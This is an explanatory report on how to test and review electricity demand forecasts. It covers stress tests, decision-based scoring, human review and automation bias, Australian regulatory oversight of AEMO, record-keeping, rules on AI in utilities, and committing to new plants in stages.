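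In a submission titled *2025 Forecast Improvement Plan*, Griffith University researcher Fletcher (2026) objects that the report does not assess forecasts of home batteries. A government subsidy began in July 2025, and the average size of new systems more than doubled to 29 kWh in six months. The AEMC counted 402 MW of new small-scale batteries in 2024–25 and more than 1,650 MW in only part of the following year.

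The omission had little effect on the results for 2024–25, most of which came before the surge. Fletcher accepts that errors in these components may matter little in the short term but expects them to matter more later. That already seems to be happening. AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026) reports that demand shifted away from the evening peak, partly because more homes ran on batteries after sunset. Planners therefore need to know how accurate the battery forecast was before they can judge the peak forecast.

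Fletcher also criticises AEMO for combining battery-electric cars with plug-in hybrids. Suppose a forecast is for 80,000 battery-electric cars and 20,000 hybrids, and the actual numbers are 60,000 and 40,000. The forecast total is correct, but if each battery-electric car takes 2,500 kWh a year from the grid and each hybrid takes 1,000 kWh, the forecast of their electricity use is 16 percent too high.

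His point about average battery sizes is similar. If two homes each use 10 kWh after sunset and have batteries of 4 and 20 kWh, the batteries supply only 14 of the 20 kWh the homes use, because the large one holds more than its owner needs. A forecast that assumed each home had the average battery of 12 kWh would show all 20 kWh covered, and so would overstate how much batteries reduce the evening peak. A check of total battery capacity would not reveal the error.

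### Stress tests

Planners cannot use past data to test a model in conditions that have never occurred, but they can change its inputs and examine how the forecast responds.

To test a forecast against a new temperature record, the modeller takes the hottest day in the data and raises the temperature one degree at a time, up to four degrees. A tree model's forecast will stop rising, so the modeller can find the fault before a heat wave occurs. Varying temperature alone may not be enough. AEMO attributed Queensland's high peak in 2023–24 to humidity as well as heat, and the state set a new demand record the next summer, according to AEMO's *Summer readiness 2025-26*. The test should therefore include humid days and long hot spells.

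To test how losing a major industry would affect a forecast, the planner removes the largest customer. In a region with an average load of 1,100 MW, closing a 300 MW smelter lowers demand by 27 percent. This case is realistic, since AEMO and the AEMC both trace forecast errors in Tasmania to unexpected outages at large industrial sites. If a model was trained only on the region's total load, the planner cannot remove the smelter, which is a good reason to forecast such customers separately.

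A solar surge test might double the number of rooftop panels in the inputs. Grid load at midday should fall sharply, and load at 9 p.m. should hardly change unless the test also adds batteries. If the evening forecast falls too, the model's estimate of the solar effect probably includes the effect of something else that changed over the same years, such as more efficient appliances. The test is worth repeating for every season. AEMO's summer outlook forecast new record lows in spring and summer, but Vorrath and Hannam link the 2026 lows to a mild winter.

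A stress test of a ten-year-ahead demand forecast can reveal an implausible response or a missing input, but not how likely the tested conditions are. There is also no actual demand yet to compare the forecast with, so a model whose forecast rises by 1 GW per degree at 44 °C may pass the test even if that slope is wrong.

### Tests on held-out regions

A stricter test, which *DemandCast* did not include, is to leave each region out of the training data in turn and forecast its demand. This checks whether the model has learned patterns that hold across regions or only those specific to the regions it was trained on. Neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so it is better to leave out whole groups of them and to test on later years as well.

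A region left out of the training data can sometimes stand in for the future. South Australia has a higher share of renewables, including rooftop solar, than the other regions in its market. A modeller could train the model on data from the other states in earlier years, when they had few panels, and test it on South Australia today. If the model fails, planners in the other states should not trust it for the 2030s.

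If the model succeeds, that is encouraging, but the result might not carry over because South Australia also differs in climate and industry. The test also leaves out anything no region has experienced. In 2015, testing on a held-out country could not have shown how data centres for artificial intelligence would affect demand, because no country had them on today's scale.

### Scoring a forecast by the decision it leads to

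All these tests compare one demand figure with another, so they don't measure how much a forecast error adds to what customers pay. To measure that, the planner runs the capacity expansion model on each past forecast, fixes the resulting plan, and tests it against the demand that actually occurred. The added cost is the cost of that plan minus the cost of the best plan for actual demand.

A simple version needs only two prices. Suppose each megawatt of surplus costs $200,000 a year and each missing megawatt costs $600,000, as in the earlier calculation of spare capacity. Forecast A is 100 MW too low in two years and 100 MW too high in two others. Forecast B is Forecast A with 120 MW added every year.

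| Capacity built | Average size of forecast error | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to forecast A | 100 MW | $160 million |
| Equal to forecast B | 120 MW | $96 million |
| Forecast A plus a margin of 100 MW | 100 MW | $80 million |

Forecast B is less accurate but leads to a much cheaper result, because shortages cost three times as much as surpluses. This does not make B the better forecast, because a planner who adds a sensible margin to forecast A does better than with either forecast alone. Decision scores should therefore compare forecasts after the planner has used earlier years to choose the best margin for each. Otherwise, forecasters can score better by hiding a margin in their figures.

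If the planner builds exactly the capacity forecast, the cost of forecast error is the pinball loss for a τ of 0.75 multiplied by $800,000 per megawatt. The full calculation with a capacity expansion model is worth running when the shape of demand matters, as in the earlier example where the annual total was exactly right but the system had too few peakers.

The scores depend on the assumed prices. If a missing megawatt cost only $200,000, building to forecast A would cost $80 million and building to B would still cost $96 million, so their order would reverse. Planners should repeat the scoring with several values of lost load and check whether the same forecast has the lowest cost each time.

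For forecasts ten years ahead, decision scoring has as few past cases to draw on as any backtest, and its result depends on past plant and fuel costs. It can still show which errors are most worth reducing, such as whether a better estimate of peak demand would save more than a better estimate of annual energy. The score also assumes that the utility acts on the forecast. The western US utilities kept buying close to their original plans after demand had stopped growing, so they would have achieved little of the measured saving from a better forecast.

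## Human review of forecasts and plans

A government signs contracts that depend on a ten-year forecast before anyone can prove the forecast right, so people have to judge it. Their review can improve the forecast if they know about a factory closure that is missing from the model's data, but it can also make the forecast worse if they have reasons to prefer a high number.

### What each reviewer can catch

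| Reviewer | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who adjusts the result | A known event that is missing from the data | Their own optimism |
| Internal model checker | Coding errors, leaks in a backtest, a forecast that stops rising in extreme heat | Assumptions that everyone in the organisation shares |
| Regulator | Unexplained changes, costs that customers should not bear | Faults in data or code that the utility does not hand over |
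| Outside expert | Weak methods and misleading accuracy measures | Recent local changes |
| Affected parties | Local facts, such as a project that has lost its site | Errors that suit them |

In 2019 a University of Adelaide team reviewed how AEMO, Australia's market operator, measured the accuracy of its forecasts. The team judged most of the practice sound and made 14 recommendations. One concerned a fault of the kind that insiders easily overlook. An internal score divided the forecast error by forecast demand instead of actual demand. If actual demand is 100 MW, forecasts of 120 and 80 MW both miss by 20 MW. Dividing by the forecast gives an error of 17 percent for the high forecast and 25 percent for the low one, so the score favoured forecasts that were too high.

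The Adelaide team worked mostly from published reports and left AEMO to decide whether the team's recommendations were technically feasible. An outside expert with so little access could not have found a wrong meter reading or a mistake in the code.

### When adjusting a forecast helps

An adjustment improves a forecast only if actual demand turns out closer to the new figure than to the old one. If a planner raises a forecast from 10,000 to 10,400 MW, demand has to exceed 10,200 MW for the change to help.

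The best-known evidence comes from companies that sell goods. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies whose staff routinely changed the figures that forecasting software produced. The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the staff were too optimistic.

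Forecasters usually need a specific reason to make a large change to a forecast, such as a promotion or a lost customer, but they may make a small one in reaction to random variation. The same is probably true of electricity forecasts. If a smelter is about to close, the planner should subtract its load from the model's forecast, but adding 1 percent because demand "feels strong" is harder to defend.

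There is less evidence from utilities. In the December 2022 storm, the two utilities that had added a margin to their forecasts had the lowest errors on the second day. They had made large upward adjustments for a good reason, since the models had trained on only a few winters, but two utilities in one storm are too few to generalise from.

A planning office can find out whether its adjustments help by keeping both the original and adjusted forecasts and comparing them with actual demand. For short-term forecasts, it will have results within a year. For ten-year forecasts, it has to assume that people who adjust one-year forecasts well also adjust longer ones well, which may not be true.

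### Over-trust in automated output

People who work with a reliable machine tend to check less. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right and pointed out events they needed to respond to. When the aid missed an event, these students responded 59 percent of the time, although their instruments displayed the event correctly, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid.

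Experience does not seem to stop people from relying too much on automation. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found this problem in both experts and beginners, whether they worked alone or in teams. Training and instructions did not prevent it.

Grid operators made the same mistake before the blackout of 14 August 2003, which reached about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working. For more than an hour the operators did not realise this, and they discounted phone calls from outside that reported trouble. The software did not use machine learning, and the official inquiry also blamed power lines that touched overgrown trees.

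Planners have more time than control-room staff, but they won't get an alarm or a phone call this year if a forecast for 2036 is wrong. A reviewer who sees a tidy chart from a model with a good record may look for reasons to agree with it. Reviewers can counter this by writing down their own estimate before they see the model's. An organisation can also include a few deliberately faulty forecasts in the review. If reviewers approve eight out of ten of those, their approval of the real one is very weak evidence that it is sound.

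Other people distrust models too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. In later experiments, people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could change its forecasts slightly. But small changes did harm in the supply-chain companies, so a manager could let staff record small disagreements without changing the forecast.

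### Australia's review rules

Australia gives forecasting and review to different bodies. AEMO makes the forecasts and uses them every two years in the Integrated System Plan, which sets out the power stations, storage and lines that the eastern grid will need. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) writes the rules for how AEMO does this. AER's *Review report* (2025) summarises these guidelines, which call for accurate and unbiased forecasts, disclosure of the inputs, assumptions and method, and as much opportunity as practicable for outsiders to take part.

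The guidelines have been in force since August 2020 and are only partly binding. The *2025 Forecasting Best Practice Compliance Report* (2025) distinguishes requirements AEMO must meet, considerations it must weigh and give reasons for, and advice it can ignore. AEMO must review its forecasting methods at least every four years, with two rounds of consultation, and must consult on the inputs and scenarios for each plan.

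For the 2026 plan, the consultation on inputs ran from July 2024 to July 2025. AEMO published a paper on the scenarios and then two drafts. It held public webinars and accepted oral submissions from consumer advocates, which helps groups that cannot afford to write long documents. The last round of submissions on the drafts closed on 31 March 2025. AEMO presented its draft data-centre forecasts to a forecasting forum on 30 April and its draft peak demand forecasts on 25 June. It published the final inputs on 31 July. Outsiders could therefore comment on the most disputed number only after the formal deadline.

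The AER objected to this in August 2025. It found that AEMO had adequately explained most of its inputs, but listed eight matters on which AEMO had to publish more information and consult again in the draft plan. The data-centre forecasts differed materially from those in earlier drafts, and the AER thought AEMO had not adequately explained how it derived them or given others enough opportunity to propose alternatives.

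One of these choices was to average two projections equally, one based on known projects and the other on economic development. If the first gave 6 TWh and the second 10 TWh, the average would be 8 TWh, but a planner who gave known projects three times as much weight would get 7 TWh. Equal weights often work well when forecasters combine models, but choosing them is still a human judgement, and outsiders had no proper chance to argue for different ones.

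The AER also noticed that AEMO had changed its price elasticities and had reversed the trend for businesses without giving a reason.

The regulator did not say whether the data-centre forecast was too high or too low. Its review covers how well AEMO explains its choices, not their merits, so a badly wrong forecast could pass if it were clearly explained. AEMO's forecast accuracy report measures errors, but only once the outcomes are known.

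A separate review checks whether AEMO followed the guidelines. In November 2025 the AER (2025) reported a single breach. AEMO had submitted its compliance report 44 business days after publishing its planning method, when the limit was 20. The AER took no further action because the delay did not affect the quality of the method. The objections to the data-centre forecast did not affect this finding because the regulator keeps the two reviews apart, so the compliance result does not show what the regulator thought of AEMO's forecasts.

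AEMO also consults every year on improvements to its forecasts. The latest round ran from 23 December 2025 to 6 February 2026, during the Australian summer holidays. AEMO made further changes in response to the submissions.

### When one ministry holds most of the power

In Ghana, one body did almost everything between 2014 and 2016, when the power ministry shut out the energy regulator and overrode the state agencies' demand forecasts. Nobody could make the ministry explain why. A review like Australia's would have forced it to publish a reason but not to lower its forecast, because the Australian Energy Regulator has no such power over the Australian Energy Market Operator.

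Pakistan's regulator can question the plan, but the government makes some of the largest changes itself. According to SDPI, the government excluded nearly 8,000 MW of expensive projects from the 2025–35 plan, which the prime minister approved. SDPI praises the decision for putting the national interest ahead of donor pressure, political entitlements and old commitments. The same pressures could bring projects back under another government, and would be easier to resist if the reasons for each exclusion were public.

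### Why reviewers may not want a correct forecast

A regulated utility usually earns a return on its investment in plants and lines but passes on fuel costs without a profit. For example, a utility might build a $1 billion plant and finance half of it with shareholders' money, on which the regulator allows a 10 percent return. The shareholders then receive about $50 million in the first year, even if the plant hardly runs, unless the regulator rules that building it was unreasonable. They would lose that income if a forecast showed that the plant was unnecessary. The economists Averch and Johnson described this bias towards capital spending in 1962.

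A low demand forecast implies slow economic growth, and few ministers want to publish that, especially if the government has promised fast growth. A high forecast also helps justify new power stations, which ministers can take credit for opening. Regulators, like planners, fear being blamed for a blackout, so they may also prefer a forecast that errs on the high side.

Others have the opposite interest. Consumer advocates want low bills, so they tend to argue for lower forecasts. Independent power producers want to sell electricity but would rather not compete with plants that utilities build at customers' expense. Hearing from all of them is useful because their biases differ, but a regulator should not assume that the right answer lies halfway between them.

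Planners accused of inflating forecasts can give good reasons for erring on the high side. The law often obliges a utility to serve every customer, and a long shortage can cost far more than a surplus. If a utility plans for low demand and cannot connect a new factory, the factory may go elsewhere, which makes the low forecast come true. Overestimates also do not prove bad faith. Much of the error in the western US plans came from a recession that few people predicted.

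These are good reasons to build a margin above the central forecast. A regulator can ask for the forecast and the margin as separate numbers, with a reason for each.

### The records a reviewer needs

A reviewer has to be able to reproduce a machine-learned forecast in order to question it. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, points out that this is hard because an AI system's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as the model, and because some models give different answers to the same question. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's opinion, but Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

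For each official forecast, the planning office should save:

- a frozen copy of the input data, including the income, weather and data-centre assumptions
- the code, the trained model, its settings and the random seed
- the raw output, before anyone adjusted it
- every adjustment, with its size, its reason and the name of the person who made it
- the name of the person who approved the forecast and had the authority to reject it

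If a supplier withdraws a model that it runs on its own computers, the utility can't rerun it and has only the saved output. The contract should therefore say how long the supplier must keep each version available. Ten years would be reasonable for a ten-year forecast.

Reviewers also need to know why a forecast changed since the last edition. Last year's forecast for 2035 might have been 10 million customers with a peak of 2 kW each, or 20 GW. This year's is 11 million customers with 2.4 kW each, or 26.4 GW. The analyst can explain the 6.4 GW increase by changing one input at a time, but the amount attributed to each input depends on which is changed first.

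| | Due to more customers (GW) | Due to higher use (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Change customers first | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Change use first | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Average of both orders | 2.2 | 4.2 |

The average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, and software for explaining machine-learned models often approximates it. The method correctly divides the change in the forecast among the inputs, but it does not show whether 2.4 kW per customer is plausible. The model may also have attributed to one input the effect of another that changed at the same time.

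The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper announced in September 2026 that it would use Google's AI weather model to improve its load forecasts, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. Its finance chief said that a one-degree error can shift load by about 100 MW, and that a shortage on a very hot or cold day could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. Google's tools will also produce financial scenarios for major projects, including a $10 billion grid expansion.

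Santee Cooper says that accountability and risk management will remain with people. It declined to say which processes it will hand over to AI agents, so outsiders cannot judge how much those people will be able to check. A bad load forecast will be obvious the next day, but a mistake in a scenario used to plan the grid expansion could go unnoticed for years.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some used in electricity supply. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions for a system in electricity supply to count as high-risk: it must be intended for use as a safety component, that use must be in managing and operating the supply, and the organisation using it must be officially designated as a critical entity. A safety component directly protects the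 infrastructure from physical harm, so systems that only inform people or reduce costs do not qualify.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, demand forecasting falls outside this definition. The Commission's examples of AI that is not high-risk include systems that forecast energy demand to optimise the grid and systems that predict consumption at national, regional or local level. It also includes 15-minute forecasts of grid imbalance, although it accepts that a fault in them could affect grid stability. The Commission classes a camera system that guards a substation as high-risk. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, describes the guidelines as non-binding, with a final version due by the end of 2026.

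The high-risk duties for this category do not apply yet. An amendment moved the start date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). McCann FitzGerald adds that systems in use before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030.

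Planning offices could still adopt the Act's duties voluntarily. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and it requires the people who oversee them to be able to override the output and to be aware of the danger of relying on it too much. But logs need to be kept for only six months, and a planner who kept them no longer than that would delete the records of a ten-year forecast long before anyone knew whether it was right.

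In May 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem advises energy companies to consider safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability, but the guidance creates no new legal duties.

In September 2026, New York's regulator went beyond advice and ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies for them, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). The regulator will compare those policies with common standards for AI governance. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives set by people, which is broad enough to include a demand forecast and perhaps even an ordinary regression. The regulator admitted that it did not know how widely the state's utilities use AI, so an inventory is a sensible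 place to start.

Stricter review may also discourage utilities from trying new technology. In E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, supporters of new grid technology complain that years of rejections by regulators have had this effect. One of them runs a business that connects technology companies with customers, so she has an interest in faster approval. The complaint is still plausible, and a regulator can partly address it by asking for full records only where a forecast supports a large investment.

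### Committing in stages

Even after a careful review, two forecasts may both remain plausible. The planner can then pay for the early steps, such as the site, permits and grid connection, and postpone the decision to build.

Suppose a 1,000 MW plant costs $1.2 billion and takes six years to build from scratch. The planner can spend $60 million to prepare now and cut the remaining time to three years, although building later will cost $1.3 billion. There is a 50 percent chance that the country will need the plant. If it opens late, each year of shortage costs customers $800 million, as in the earlier example of a 1,000 MW shortage.

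| Choice | Cost if demand is low ($m) | Cost if demand is high ($m) | Average ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Prepare, then build on time | 60 | 1,360 | 710 |
| Prepare, then build one year late | 60 | 2,160 | 1,110 |
| Prepare, then build two years late | 60 | 2,960 | 1,510 |

Preparing first is much cheaper if the planner acts on time, and it is still slightly cheaper with a delay of one year. With a delay of two years, it would have been better to build at once. The planner therefore needs to agree in advance on the level of demand that will trigger construction:

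trigger = usable capacity ÷ [(1 + reserve margin) × (1 + growth rate)^(years to build)]

A country with 12 GW of usable capacity and a 15 percent reserve margin that expects peak demand to grow 4 percent a year has to start building a new plant when peak demand reaches 8.2 GW if construction takes six years, but can wait until 9.3 GW if it takes three. If demand grows at only 2 percent a year, it takes almost six years to rise from 8.2 to 9.3 GW, and the planner can use that time to notice that the forecast was too high.

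The trigger should be a number that nobody involved can easily manipulate. Metered peak demand is better than connection requests, which developers can inflate, though metering understates demand where there are power cuts. Whoever agrees the trigger should also name the person who has to act on it. Otherwise a utility may carry on with its original plan, as many did in the western United States after 2008.

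Two nuclear projects in South Carolina illustrate the cost of cancelling at different stages. Duke Energy spent more than $500 million on licensing and preparation for its Lee plant, and in 2017 it asked regulators for permission to cancel the project before construction had started. Santee Cooper and its partner abandoned two partly built reactors at the Summer plant the same year, after spending about $9 billion.

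Rising construction costs and the reactor supplier's bankruptcy influenced both decisions more than demand did, so neither is a clean test of staged planning. Duke's preparation was also expensive, and North Carolina's regulators later let it recover the state's share of the cost from customers. But stopping after the first stage cost about one-eighteenth as much as stopping halfway through construction.

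A buyer can get similar protection by paying a supplier for the right to delay a plant. If a year's delay costs $20 million and an idle plant costs $200 million a year in fixed payments, delaying is worthwhile whenever the buyer expects not to need the plant that year. Investors will want a higher price for this contract because they take on part of the risk that demand falls short. The higher price is probably worth paying for a government that has several competing forecasts and no good way to choose between them.
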